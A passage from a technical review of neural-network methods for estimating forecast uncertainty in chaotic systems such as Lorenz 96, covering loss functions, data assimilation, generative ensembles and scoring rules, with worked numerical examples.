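- ensemble loss: (s − sₑ)², where sₑ is the variance of an ensemble forecast for the same day
- squared-error loss: (s − ε²)²
- likelihood loss: ln s + ε²/s, which is twice the logarithmic score of a normal forecast, without its constant.

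The squared-error and likelihood losses need no ensemble. That may seem odd, because each past forecast supplies only one error, and one error does not reveal a variance. They work because training averages over many cases. Take all the cases with the same input, and let v be the average of ε² among them. Then

average of (s − ε²)² = (s − v)² + variance of ε².

The last term does not depend on s, so the loss is smallest when s = v. For the likelihood loss,

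average of (ln s + ε²/s) = ln s + v/s,

and the slope of this expression, 1/s − v/s², is zero only when s = v. Neither argument assumes that the errors are normally distributed, although turning the variance into a 90% interval usually does. In practice no two inputs are identical, and the network has to average over similar ones.

Squared errors are much noisier targets than ensemble variances. For normal errors, a single ε² has a standard deviation of 1.41v, so estimating v to within about 10% takes 200 similar cases. The variance of a 50-member ensemble has a standard deviation of only 0.20v, so four cases are enough. A network trained on ensemble variances can therefore learn from much less data, but it also learns any errors in those variances.

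The squared-error and likelihood losses also weight the same mistake differently. Under the squared-error loss, a variance that is 10% wrong adds 81 times as much to the loss in a state where errors are three times as large. The likelihood loss exceeds its minimum by ln(s/v) + v/s − 1, where s is the stated variance and v the correct one. This depends only on the ratio of s to v, so the same percentage error counts equally in calm and active states. The likelihood loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, adding 6.7 when the stated variance is a tenth of the correct value and 1.4 when it is ten times the correct value.

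### When training becomes unstable

This heavy penalty on small variances can destabilize training. The slope of the likelihood loss for one case is (s − ε²)/s². If the network predicts a variance s of 0.01 and the error ε is 1, the slope is −9,900, compared with −1.98 for the squared-error loss. One such case can outweigh the other 49 in a training batch of 50.

The likelihood loss also has no lower limit. If a flexible network reproduces a training outcome exactly, then ε = 0, and the loss keeps falling as s approaches zero. The network will then predict tiny variances for new forecasts whose errors are of ordinary size.

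Training the mean and the variance together creates a feedback between them. The likelihood loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance s, so once the network has raised s in a difficult state, improving the mean there reduces the loss by less. Sacco and colleagues avoided this by training the mean first, but very uncertain cases then count as much as predictable ones when the network learns the correction. The results also depended strongly on the training settings.

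### Results with a perfect model

Sacco and colleagues compared the networks with a 50-member ensemble and with the single uncorrected forecast. They gave the single forecast a constant standard deviation taken from its past errors. When the forecast model was perfect, all the methods were about equally accurate at six hours, and the ensemble mean was slightly more accurate than the others at five days. At ten days the ensemble mean was the most accurate, followed by the networks and then the uncorrected forecast. The networks had learned to remove some of the detail that was no longer predictable, as averaging an ensemble does.

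The ensemble's spread had the highest correlation with the size of the error at all three lead times. The network trained on ensemble variances came next at six hours and five days, and at ten days the three networks were about equal. All three networks did better than a constant standard deviation, which cannot correlate with the error, so a single forecast contains information about its own reliability. But the networks' standard deviations varied less than the ensemble's, as expected, because the networks average over similar states while the ensemble starts from 50 states chosen for that day.

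The ensemble was too narrow at five and ten days, as noted earlier, and the network trained on its variances had the same fault.

### Results with an imperfect model

When the two-scale system was the truth and the forecast model had only one scale, the corrected forecasts were more accurate than the ensemble mean at every lead time. The networks also had much better coverage at five and ten days. The ensemble had the worst coverage, worse even than the single forecast with a constant standard deviation.

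The PIT histograms for five-day forecasts support the same conclusion. Sacco and colleagues measured how far each histogram departed from flat, where zero is flat. The ensemble's histogram was U-shaped and scored 0.80, while that of the network trained with the likelihood loss scored 0.09. The networks' estimates now correlated with the error as well as the ensemble's did.

This ensemble was easy to beat on calibration because all 50 members used the same faulty equations, with nothing to represent model error, so their spread was too small. The constant standard deviation did well, which shows how much of the calibration comes simply from fitting to past errors. A harder test would have used the same archive to remove the ensemble's bias and rescale its spread. Even the network trained on the ensemble's variances had better coverage than the ensemble, partly because its corrected forecasts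 had smaller errors.

The ensemble mean tended to be too high when it was unusually high and too low when it was unusually low. The networks' correction removed nearly all of this pattern, but it also made forecasts of extreme values less common. The corrected state is an average of possible outcomes and may not resemble any of them. In a system of this size and forcing, the slow variables have a standard deviation of about 5.1. The best five-day correction in the input trials had a typical error of 2.9, and an ideal correction with that error would have a standard deviation of only √(5.1² − 2.9²), or 4.2.

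### The analysis as a stand-in for the truth

At six hours, the networks trained on errors gave intervals that were too narrow because the forecast and the analysis have similar errors. Their errors are similar because the data assimilation system computes the analysis from practically the same forecast.

The one-variable filter described earlier shows what goes wrong. The forecast had an error variance of 0.25 and the observation an error variance of 1, so the analysis moved a fifth of the way towards the observation and had an error variance of 0.2. The average squared difference between forecast and analysis is then 0.2² × (0.25 + 1), or 0.05. A network trained on this difference would state a variance of 0.05 when the correct value is 0.25, and its 90% intervals would contain the truth 54% of the time. For any optimal filter of this kind,

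variance of (forecast − analysis) = forecast error variance − analysis error variance.

The network gets information only about the part of the error that the new observations removed, not about the part that the forecast and the analysis share.

Sacco and colleagues measured 63% coverage. If the errors were normal, variances about 30% of the correct size would produce that coverage. Retraining on the true states raised coverage to 87% and reduced the typical error of the corrected forecast from 0.12 to 0.10.

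### The trial on sea-level pressure

Sacco and colleagues repeated the test on three-day forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The forecasts covered the years 2000 to 2019 and a region of the South Atlantic between 40°S and 60°S, reduced to a grid of 10 by 10 points. The networks took the pressure forecast at 0, 36 and 72 hours as input. Using more than 500 units per hidden layer brought little improvement. A network with 500 units per hidden layer has about 450,000 weights, and there were 5,096 training forecasts.

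The networks' corrected forecasts were more accurate than the ensemble mean, and their intervals had better coverage. The PIT histogram's departure from flatness was 0.15 for the networks and 1.03 for the ensemble. The ensemble had only five members, which probably explains part of the gap in both coverage and flatness.

The ensemble's spread still correlated more strongly with the error than the networks' standard deviations did, even though the ensemble was small. A standard deviation calculated from five members has a random error of roughly 35%, which lowers its correlation with anything. The networks may have lacked the information they needed. A weather system moving at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the whole region in three days, so much of the uncertainty comes from weather that was outside the region, or high above the surface, when the forecast began.

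On 20 June 2019, when an intense cyclone lay in the region, the networks and the ensemble both put the greatest uncertainty at the cyclone and to its east. The network's map was smoother and seemed to follow the pressure, with higher uncertainty where pressure was lower. This rule is sensible because low-pressure systems change quickly and involve small-scale processes that global models represent poorly. But a network that relies on it would predict similar uncertainty for two equally deep cyclones, even if one was much easier to forecast.

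### Estimating covariances during data assimilation

Data assimilation is a natural use for these networks, since it requires an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty every few hours. It is harder than putting an error bar on a forecast because it also requires the covariances between variables, which determine how an observation at one place corrects the state at another. Another difficulty is that assimilation uses short lead times, at which the analysis is a poor substitute for the truth.

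In *Online machine-learning forecast uncertainty estimation for sequential data assimilation*, Sacco, Pulido and colleagues (2023) built such a system for a two-scale Lorenz 96 truth with 100 slow and 3,200 fast variables. The forecast model again left out the fast variables, and the observations covered every second slow variable. In each cycle, the model makes one forecast from the latest analysis. A small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position around the ring, takes both as input and estimates each variable's error variance and its error covariances with neighbours up to five places away. A Kalman filter then uses these estimates to combine the forecast with the new observations.

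The likelihood loss for a full covariance matrix requires the matrix's determinant and inverse. In preliminary trials, networks trained with this loss caused serious numerical instability when they ran inside a cycle with about a hundred variables. Sacco and colleagues therefore used the squared-error loss, with each product of two errors as the target for the corresponding covariance. This avoids the inverse but doesn't guarantee that the network's output is a valid covariance matrix. For example, if the network gives three neighbours variances of 1, adjacent covariances of 0.8 and a covariance of zero between the outer two, some weighted sum of the three would have a negative variance.

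The researchers measured the training errors against the true state and against two substitutes for it, and scored the analyses that resulted:

| Training target | Error of the resulting analyses |
|---|---|
| True state | 0.359 |
| A random member of the analysis ensemble | 3.5% higher |
| Mean of the analysis ensemble | 10% higher |

Sacco and colleagues wrote that it was not clear why a random member worked better than the mean as a training target, but the formula in the discussion of the analysis suggests a reason. Training on the mean leaves out the analysis error variance. A random member differs from the mean by an amount with roughly that variance, so training on it restores the missing part. The researchers also multiplied all the variances by a constant, but this cannot fully correct for training on the mean because the missing fraction varies from place to place. It varies because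 the forecast and the analysis share more of their error where there are no observations.

The researchers compared each network with the size of ensemble Kalman filter that would be equally accurate. A network trained on random members from a five-member filter matched a filter with 15 members, because training had averaged out much of the sampling noise in the small ensembles. The equivalent was 35 members for a network trained on random members from a 100-member filter, and more than 300 for one trained on the true state. The last figure exaggerates the improvement, because a slight gain in accuracy corresponds to a great many members when the ensemble is already large. Adding members reduces error very little at that size, since it does not correct the model's equations.

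The system ran stably for 15,000 cycles, but stable settings were difficult to find. A network could fit its training data well and still fail in the cycle, where its mistakes affect the next forecast and therefore its own next input. Strong regularization, which keeps the weights small, prevented overfitting but made the covariances almost the same in every state.

The 2026 ECMWF report *Data driven emulation of background error variance in variational data assimilation* describes a more cautious approach for a global weather model. Its network takes five ensemble members as input and reproduces the uncertainty information of a 50-member ensemble, with comparable forecast performance. Unlike a single forecast, five members provide some direct evidence about the day's uncertainty.

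### Why one state can reveal its own uncertainty

A single forecast has no spread, so its uncertainty must be estimated another way. In a data assimilation cycle, this uncertainty depends on how much the system amplifies old errors and how much new observations reduce them. The effect of any earlier uncertainty soon fades.

A one-variable example shows how quickly. Suppose errors double between observations, and each observation has an error variance of R = 1. If the forecast error variance is P in one cycle, then in the next it is

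P(next) = 4 × P·R/(P + R).

The variance P after five cycles is 2.9 if it starts at 0.1 and 3.0 if it starts at 100. It approaches 3 whatever the starting value. If the growth factor varies from cycle to cycle, P depends on the growth over the last few cycles.

In a deterministic system, the present state determines the path that led to it, and that path determines how errors have recently grown. The state therefore contains the information needed to calculate P, provided that the observations have always been of the same kind. In a successful cycle, the forecast is close enough to the true state to have had nearly the same history.

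Sakov (2024), in *On building the state error covariance from a state estimate*, turned this reasoning into two algorithms without machine learning. *Elucidating the performance of data assimilation neural networks for chaotic dynamics* (Bocquet, Finn and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Both algorithms trace the current state back several steps. One then carries a set of small perturbations forward along the path and calculates the covariance from the evolved perturbations. The other carries a covariance matrix forward and also reduces it at each step, as observations would. On the 40-variable Lorenz 96 system, the second algorithm was as accurate as a well-tuned ensemble Kalman filter. Sakov did not find it surprising that a system could do well without passing a covariance from one cycle to the next, since 4D-Var, a standard method that fits a model path to the observations within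 a time window, does not pass one on either.

### Filtering without an ensemble

Sakov was responding to *Accurate deep learning-based filtering for chaotic dynamics* (Bocquet, Farchi and colleagues, 2024), which had a network learn the whole analysis step. The network takes the forecast and the difference between the observations and the forecast, scaled by the observation error variance, and returns the correction to the state. The training data contained no covariances and no analyses from another system. The researchers ran the network inside the forecast cycle on simulated data and adjusted its weights to bring its analyses closer to the true state, which also avoids the problem of using an analysis as the training target.

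They used the 40-variable system with F = 8 and observed every variable every 0.05 time units, with an error of 1. The typical errors of the analyses were:

| Method | Forecasts per cycle | Analysis error |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Var, which uses the same covariances every time | 1 | 0.40 |
| Network that cannot read the forecast state | 1 | 0.382 |
| Network that reads one forecast | 1 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
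| Ensemble Kalman filter, 20 members | 20 | 0.191 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter, 40 members | 40 | 0.179 |

Giving the network up to 40 forecasts instead of one made no real difference. Removing the forecast state doubled the error, bringing it almost to the level of 3D-Var, so the network's advantage over 3D-Var came from information in that state.

Bocquet and colleagues then checked whether the network had an implicit estimate of its uncertainty. They held the forecast fixed, fed in many random observation differences and measured how the correction responded. In an ordinary Kalman filter, this response reveals the analysis error covariance. The covariance they recovered changed with the state and was close to that of the 40-member filter. The variances in the ten most uncertain directions were nearly the same.

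They explain this with the multiplicative ergodic theorem, under which almost every state on an attractor has its own set of directions in which errors grow or decay. They conjecture that a version of the theorem applies to the whole assimilation cycle, and that the network has learned the resulting link between a state and its error covariance.

### What the result depends on

The one-variable example shows why the observing network matters. When R increases from 1 to 4, the forecast error variance settles at 12 instead of 3, although the system's states and error growth are unchanged. A neural network trained to predict a variance of 3 from the state would then give standard deviations half the correct size, and its 90% intervals would contain the truth only 59% of the time. The covariance network of Sacco and colleagues has this limitation because it takes only states as input and was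 trained with a fixed pattern of observations.

Bocquet and colleagues' network is less rigid because the size of the observation error is built into its input. After training with an observation error of 1, it also worked with errors from 0.1 to 3, although it was slightly less accurate than a tuned ensemble filter when the error was below 1. They trained another network with a randomly varying share of the variables observed. It matched or nearly matched the ensemble filter when 35% to 65% of the variables were observed, and was stable but less accurate outside that range.

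A small attractor is not essential. The researchers ran the network they had trained on 40 variables, unchanged, on rings of 20 to 160 variables, and the analysis error stayed between 0.188 and 0.197. If the attractor's dimension grows in proportion to the ring, it is about 108 with 160 variables, which is far too many dimensions for a network to have memorized complete states. The network appears to recognize local patterns. A stretch of seven neighbouring variables has at most seven dimensions, so by the rough estimate used earlier for the whole attractor, about 10 million examples would cover it to within a tenth of its width. One pass through the training data provided about 150 million.

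The result requires that the uncertainty at each place depend mainly on the nearby state, and that the same patterns recur everywhere. Lorenz 96 satisfies both conditions unusually well because every position on the ring obeys the same equation. The atmosphere is less uniform, with mountains, coasts and different climates at different latitudes. Bocquet and colleagues warn that even in a larger version of the same model, a network would need further training if the local behaviour changed.

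Their 2026 study also tested longer gaps between observations. They built a network that had to calculate a covariance from the forecast and apply it as a Kalman filter does. With observations every six hours, this network was as accurate as the full network, which supports the covariance explanation. As the gap grew, it became less accurate than even the ordinary ensemble filter. The full network, retrained for each gap, stayed about as accurate as the iterative ensemble Kalman filter, a more computationally demanding method designed for strongly nonlinear conditions. The full network had learned to respond more than proportionally to large differences between forecast and observations, which no fixed covariance can do.

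Bocquet and colleagues used a perfect forecast model in all these experiments, and they scored the accuracy of the analysis, not the calibration of any stated uncertainty. The theorem guarantees that the growing directions depend on the state, but not that they vary smoothly enough for a network to learn them from a finite record. The researchers still consider ensembles essential for probabilistic forecasts, especially when the possible states form separate groups. They suggest that their network could help create an ensemble, though they have not yet tested this. Feeding it slightly different observations would give a set of analyses, which the forecast model could then run forward.

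## Networks that produce an ensemble or a distribution

With the error networks in the previous section, a conventional model still makes the forecast. An emulator replaces that model, so it has to produce both the forecast and its uncertainty. Because it runs on its own output, errors in the spread at one step affect every later step.

### Where the spread comes from

The simplest method is to start one trained emulator from several slightly different states, as weather centres do with their models. The spread then represents uncertainty in the initial state and nothing else. Chen and Li (2021), in *BAMCAFE*, note that such ensembles can have systematically less spread than those of physics-based models. One possible cause is training on squared error, which makes a network return the average outcome for each input. The variance of the outcomes has two parts,

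total variance = variance of the averages + average variance around them,

and the ensemble contains only the first. The second part is tiny over one short step but large when a network jumps straight to a distant lead time. At very long lead times, the best network of this kind returns the long-run mean from every starting state, so its ensemble has no spread at all. Chen and Li restore the missing part by widening each member's forecast according to the errors that the network made on validation data. The sum of the widened forecasts can have several peaks.

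Another method is to train the same network design several times, starting from different random weights. The networks' predictions are similar where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so their spread represents uncertainty about the emulator. The spread doesn't account for error in the initial state unless the researcher also perturbs the inputs.

Dropout produces an ensemble from a single trained network by switching off a random fraction p of its units in each run. If unit i contributes aᵢ to an output, and the network multiplies the surviving contributions by 1/(1 − p) to compensate, the variance of the output is

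p/(1 − p) · Σaᵢ².

With 100 units that contribute 0.1 each and p = 0.1, the output averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 0.33. Researchers usually interpret this spread as uncertainty about the weights, but its size depends directly on the chosen p and does not necessarily shrink with more training data.

A Bayesian network learns a distribution for each weight, and each ensemble member uses its own random draw of all the weights. In *Exploring Bayesian deep learning for weather forecasting with the Lorenz 84 system*, Liu, Attema and Hazeleger applied this to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of states and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. They added a seasonal cycle to Lorenz 84, a three-variable model of the westerly jet and the large waves on it. For comparison, they produced a true ensemble by running the model's equations from starting values perturbed by 0.01%. The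 network's forecasts stayed close to the attractor, but their spread did not cover that of the true ensemble. Liu et al. attribute this to the system's strong sensitivity to the perturbation.

A more basic reason to expect a mismatch is that training fixes the distributions of the weights, so a larger error in today's observations would not widen them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the probabilistic forecasts as reliable. They compared these forecasts with persistence, which assumes that nothing changes, and with a linear statistical model, both of which are easier to beat than an ensemble run with the true equations. A Bayesian network can also represent scatter in the data if it outputs a scatter for each draw of the weights. Mansfield used one this way as a Lorenz 96 closure, to separate scatter in the data from uncertainty about the weights.

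A generative network, which turns each draw of random numbers into a different forecast, can represent any scatter among outcomes that followed the same input, including scatter caused by hidden variables. It can also represent initial error if the training inputs contain the same kind of error as the inputs at forecast time. Whether the spread is the right size depends on the training, because the design does not ensure it.

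### Training with proper scoring rules

If a network outputs a formula for the probability density, researchers can train it to minimize the logarithmic score. A generative network outputs only samples, so they train it with a score that they can estimate from samples, such as CRPS or the energy score. For each training case, the network produces M forecasts from the same input, each with its own set of random numbers. The researchers score these forecasts together against the one outcome that occurred, then adjust the weights to reduce the score, holding the random numbers fixed.

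For a single variable, the slope of the corrected CRPS with respect to member xᵢ is

(1/M) · sign(xᵢ − y) − 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σₖ sign(xᵢ − xₖ),

where y is the outcome and the sign function is 1, 0 or −1. The first term pulls the member towards the outcome, and the second pushes it away from the other members. If ten members are all too high, the slope is 0.2 for the lowest and 0 for the highest. Training therefore moves the lowest member towards the outcome and leaves the highest in place, which widens the ensemble. If the outcome lies in the middle, with five members on each side, the slope is 0.09 in size for the two members nearest the outcome and 0 for the two at the ends. The ensemble then contracts. Over many cases the two effects balance when the forecast distribution is correct.

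Successive states of a Lorenz system are not independent, but the usual theory of training assumes independent cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues proved that minimizing the summed score over one long record still leads to the right weights if the record's statistics stabilize and states far apart in time are nearly independent. They admit these conditions are hard to verify.

The main alternative is adversarial training. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator is trained to produce forecasts that a second network, the critic, can't distinguish from the training data. Training alternates between the two networks and is often unstable. In mode collapse, the generator produces almost the same forecast whatever random numbers it receives, so the ensemble loses its spread. The training loss is also a poor measure of progress because it depends on how good the critic is at the time.

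Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the two approaches on Lorenz 63, where the networks saw one variable, and on the slow variables of a two-scale Lorenz 96 system. A recurrent network read ten successive observations and forecast the next. For training with a scoring rule, they tried six learning rates and drew ten forecasts per case, although as few as three worked as well. They searched much harder for good adversarial settings, with 392 runs for the original GAN and 1,568 for a more stable variant, the Wasserstein GAN. The Lorenz 96 results were:

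| Training method | Calibration error | Normalized forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kernel score | 0.220 | 0.016 |
| Energy score plus kernel score | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| GAN, most accurate settings | 0.464 | 0.035 |
| GAN, best-calibrated settings | 0.267 | 0.150 |
| Wasserstein GAN, most accurate settings | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Wasserstein GAN, best-calibrated settings | 0.057 | 0.108 |

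A network with no spread would have a calibration error of about 0.5, because its intervals would contain almost no outcomes while their stated coverage averaged 50%. The most accurate GAN had a calibration error of 0.464, so it had lost nearly all useful spread. The Wasserstein GAN could be well calibrated, but only with forecast errors more than six times as large as those of the network trained with the energy score.

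The poor calibration of the kernel score is surprising because this score is strictly proper. It replaces the distances in the energy score with a similarity k that falls from 1 towards 0 as two states move apart:

kernel score = E k(X, X′) − 2E k(X, y), with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2γ²).

When the width γ is much larger than the forecast errors, k is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2γ². For one variable with forecast mean μ and variance v, the average of (X − X′)² is 2v and the average of (X − y)² is v + (μ − y)². Substituting both gives

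kernel score ≈ −1 + (μ − y)²/γ².

The variance cancels, so the score is nearly the squared error of the mean and barely depends on spread. This would explain why the kernel score gave the lowest forecast error but poor calibration. One-step forecast errors are so small that a γ suited to the whole attractor could easily be too wide for them. Adding the energy score makes the combined score sensitive to spread again.

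Small differences in the table may not carry over to other systems. The sum of the two scores gave the best calibration on Lorenz 96 but the worst of the three scoring rules on Lorenz 63, with an error of 0.100, compared with 0.038 for the energy score alone. The advantage over the original GAN is clearer and also appeared in three-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height field, a standard measure of large-scale weather. There, an energy score that also compared local patches of the map gave a calibration error of 0.055, compared with 0.31 to 0.48 for the GANs.

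### Scoring several steps at once

A one-step score cannot show how errors at successive steps are related. Suppose a model adds an error with standard deviation s at each step, and the system does not amplify these errors. After eight steps, the total error has a standard deviation of about 2.8s if the errors are independent, and 8s if the same error repeats at every step. The one-step distribution is the same in both cases, so only a score over several steps can distinguish them.

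Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, used the CRPS to train a random forcing in the slow equations of the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. This model has at most 160 adjustable parameters and is not a neural emulator. They used the same settings as Arnold and colleagues, including c = 4 and c = 10. Each training case started 20 members from the exact slow state, so all the spread came from the forcing. The loss summed the plain CRPS over the eight slow variables at each step of 0.005 time units, then averaged over the steps.

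The forcing was either additive noise, which had the same strength in every state, or multiplicative noise, whose strength depended on how strongly certain spatial patterns were present. For additive noise, training over eight steps gave more accurate forecasts than training over two, and 32 steps were about as good as eight. At 128 and 200 steps, or 0.64 and 1 time units, training became unstable because chaos made the late part of each forecast so sensitive that a slight change in the forcing altered it completely.

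Neither kind of noise gave the right spread in tests with 50 members and 100 starting states. The additive models spread too much at every lead time. The multiplicative models had smaller errors but too little spread, until about 1.5 time units for c = 4 and 1 time unit for c = 10. Ephrati and Woodfield then multiplied the spread term of the CRPS by a weight α:

loss = average |xᵢ − y| − (α/2) × average |xᵢ − xₖ|.

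With α = 1 the loss is the plain CRPS, and with α = 0 it is only the members' average absolute error. They retrained the multiplicative model over eight steps with several values of α. As α fell, the spread shrank and the error of the ensemble mean grew. The spread term therefore also improved accuracy, and they suggest it does this by keeping the members from collapsing together and overfitting. For c = 10, the models with small α began with little spread but later had more than the model with α = 1, because they had become more sensitive to small differences, which then grew faster.

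A simple case shows how strongly α affects the spread. Let the outcomes be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the M members be independent draws from a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation s. Apart from a constant factor, the average loss is

√(1 + s²) − a·s/√2, with a = α(1 − 1/M),

because the plain CRPS includes the self-pairs. The loss is smallest when

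s = a/√(2 − a²).

With 20 members, this gives a best s of 0.91 for α = 1, 0.36 for α = 0.5 and 0 for α = 0. Even with α = 1, the loss is lowest for an ensemble that is 9% too narrow. Ephrati and Woodfield capped α at 1 to keep the loss from becoming negative, but with 20 members it can become negative only when α exceeds 20/19, or about 1.05. At α = 20/19, the loss is the corrected CRPS and the best s is 1. Reducing α could help models with too much spread, such as those with additive noise, but it moved the multiplicative model further from calibration.

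### Carrying a mean and a covariance forward

Jahanshahi and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation Networks for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, avoid sampling altogether. One network learns the rate of change f of the mean state μ, and another learns the random noise Q that the system adds. A standard solver then steps two equations forward together:

dμ/dt = f(μ)

dΣ/dt = JΣ + ΣJᵀ + Q.

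Σ is the covariance matrix, and J contains the derivatives of f, which give the growth of small errors. The second equation is the continuous form of the rule P(next) = GPGᵀ + Q. It can represent an uncertain initial state and new errors added during the forecast, as long as all errors stay small. The forecast distribution is normal by construction.

They tested the method on 100 simulated Lorenz 63 runs of 15 time units, with observation noise of 0.1, or a little over 1% of the standard deviation of X. The networks took 20 observations as input and forecast the next 50 steps of 0.01 time units. The baseline was an ensemble of eight separately trained networks with no noise term. The new method's 95% intervals contained about 95% of the outcomes, while the ensemble's contained at most 57%, but the new method's mean forecast had a larger squared error at every lead time. A perfect ensemble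 of eight would cover about 89%, so the small number of members explains only a little of the ensemble's shortfall. A more important cause is that the spread among separately trained networks measures only how much the training left undetermined. Giving each network a noise term or perturbed inputs would have made the comparison fairer.

This test was very unlikely to reveal a non-normal distribution. The forecasts extended only half a time unit, in which an error of 0.1 grows to about 0.16 at the average rate. The two lobes are about 17 apart in X, so the possible states would rarely have had time to split between them. Even if they had, coverage would not have revealed the split. If half the states are near X = 8.5 and half near −8.5, the normal 95% interval is 0 ± 16.6, which contains both groups.

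At longer lead times, a split would also damage the forecast of the mean. Averaging the third Lorenz equation over all the possible states gives

d(mean Z)/dt = (mean X)(mean Y) + covariance of X and Y − b · (mean Z).

The method's equation for the mean leaves out the covariance. If the states divide equally between the two steady convection states, the means of X and Y are zero and their covariance is 72. This balances b × 27, which is also 72, so the mean of Z stays at 27. Without the covariance, the method's mean of Z would decay towards zero even if f had learned the Lorenz equations perfectly. The predicted mean would approach the state of no convection, which almost none of the possible solutions are in, and the covariance equation would let the spread near that state grow far beyond the size of the attractor.

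### Passing a whole distribution through the network

Yang, Du and Aslett (2026), in *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, allow for splits with a recurrent mixture-density network, which describes each variable as a weighted sum of five normal distributions. To use this output as the next input, the method converts each variable's distribution into 50 numbers, one for each of 50 evenly spaced centres. A normal component with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes

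√(ℓ²/(ℓ² + σ²)) · exp(−(μ − c)²/(2(ℓ² + σ²)))

to the number for centre c, where ℓ is a width that the network learns. The numbers for a mixture are the weighted sums of those for its components, so the conversion requires no sampling.

The conversion preserves a split between two groups that would be lost if the distribution were reduced to its mean and standard deviation. With ℓ = 2, the conversion gives 0.0007 at c = 0 for two equal groups at X = ±8.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. It gives 0.23 for a single normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation. The network can therefore respond differently to the two cases.

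Yang and colleagues observed all three Lorenz 63 variables every 0.05 time units, with noise of 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of each variable's standard deviation. They trained networks on the logarithmic score, averaged over all the steps of a forecast, and lengthened the forecasts in stages to a final 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps (6.4 time units). The baselines were the climatological distribution and a 128-member ensemble run with the true equations, which they smoothed into a continuous distribution. With 1% noise, the ensemble was competitive with the networks. As the noise increased, the networks trained over 64 and 128 steps equalled or beat it at nearly all lead times.

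A network can outperform the true equations here because the equations' ensemble started from a normal distribution around a single noisy observation, while the network received five observations. Averaging five independent errors can reduce their size by a factor of √5. At the usual rate of error growth, that reduction adds ln(√5)/0.906, or 0.9 time units, of lead time. The network could also learn which states never occur on the attractor. Yang and colleagues make the same point in general terms and acknowledge that their baseline lacks proper data assimilation.

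Unlike the half-unit forecasts of Jahanshahi and Zhu, this test was long enough to expose a failure to capture non-normal distributions. Noise of 1% takes about five time units to grow to the distance between the centre and a lobe, and noise of 8% takes about three. The logarithmic score also penalises a forecast that misses a split. For the two groups in the example, a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation scores 1.45 worse than the correct mixture. In one case, Yang and colleagues compared the network's distributions of X with those from 10,000 runs of the true equations, and the network reproduced the stretching and the irregular shapes. Testing a version with a single normal component would have shown how much the mixtures contributed to the scores.

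The test could not detect errors in the relationships between variables, because the network describes and scores each variable separately. On the thin Lorenz 63 attractor, X and Y usually have the same sign, which a network can learn from the training data. With 40 variables, many more combinations are possible. A joint distribution would avoid the problem, but the number of covariances in each component grows with the square of the number of variables.

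### When a network runs on its own output

Pacchiardi and colleagues report Lorenz results only for forecasts of the next observation. An emulator that is perfectly calibrated for the next observation can still lose that calibration when it uses its own forecasts as input to predict further ahead.

Intervals that are calibrated for one step can be too narrow for longer forecasts, partly because an emulator's errors repeat. For example, a Lorenz 63 emulator with steps of 0.05 time units might have one-step errors with a standard deviation of s and add random noise with the same standard deviation, so that its one-step intervals are calibrated. If the noise is independent at each step and errors grow by the usual factor of e^(0.906 × 0.05), or 1.046, per step, the forecast spread after one time unit is 7.35s. But if the actual errors come from a badly fitted part of the network and stay the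 same throughout a forecast, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 31.8s, and the 95% intervals contain the truth only 35% of the time. Real errors probably lie between these extremes, since nearby states tend to produce similar errors.

Correlations between variables matter for the same reason. If errors grow fastest along the sum of two variables, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation in that direction is about 1.38 (√1.9) times what it would be if the errors were independent. An emulator that draws the two errors independently can be calibrated for each variable at the first step and still have too little spread later.

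A network can also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained separate networks to forecast 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 steps ahead, each starting from a normal distribution. To reach other lead times, they chained the networks, as some AI weather models do, so that a seven-step forecast used the four-, two- and one-step networks in turn. The scores fluctuated wildly with lead time because the later networks received irregular distributions from the earlier ones. Forecasts from networks that ran repeatedly on their own output, but were trained over only 16 or 32 steps, also deteriorated quickly beyond that range.

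More observation noise improved the long forecasts of these networks, which were trained on short forecasts. Over a short training forecast, the distributions stay narrow and nearly normal with 1% noise, but with 8% noise they may already be split, so the network learns to handle split distributions as inputs. Short training can also leave random closures unstable. In Ephrati and Woodfield's study, the multiplicative model trained over eight steps had a much lower training loss than the additive one (0.28 against 0.72 for c = 4), but it became numerically unstable in a run of 3,000 time units.

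The Gaussian-process forecast of Lorenz 96 by Gu and colleagues kept its coverage close to 95% over 900 steps. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and becomes less certain far from the training examples. Over the first 500 steps, its 95% intervals contained 93.9% of the values and were on average only 0.035 wide, while the values had a standard deviation of 3.5. A linear method reached 91.6% with intervals 20 wide. Calculating from the figures for 500 and 900 steps gives 95.5% coverage and an average width of 5.9 for the last 400 steps, so the intervals widened as the forecast lost accuracy. However, these figures come from the single, unusually favourable forecast described earlier.

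Training over more steps is the obvious remedy, but chaos limits the number of steps. Ephrati and Woodfield's training became unstable at 0.64 time units, while Yang and colleagues trained over 6.4 time units of Lorenz 63, in which a small error grows about 330-fold. The different systems may partly explain this, as may Yang and colleagues' gradual lengthening of the forecasts, but forecasting a distribution instead of individual members probably helped too. A slight change in the weights can send an individual member to the other lobe, but it changes the forecast distribution much less. At long lead times, that distribution approaches the climatological one whatever the starting state.

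## Learned error terms inside an incomplete model

An emulator has to learn the whole rule for how the state changes, including the parts researchers already know, while a closure keeps the known equations and supplies only the missing part. The closure affects an ensemble's spread as well as its accuracy, because unresolved processes can push the same large-scale state in different directions.

### The closure problem

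In the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, the slow variables depend on the fast ones only through the sum in the upper equation. If U stands for this term, (hc/b) · ΣYⱼ, the forecast model for the slow variables is

dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − U(Xₖ).

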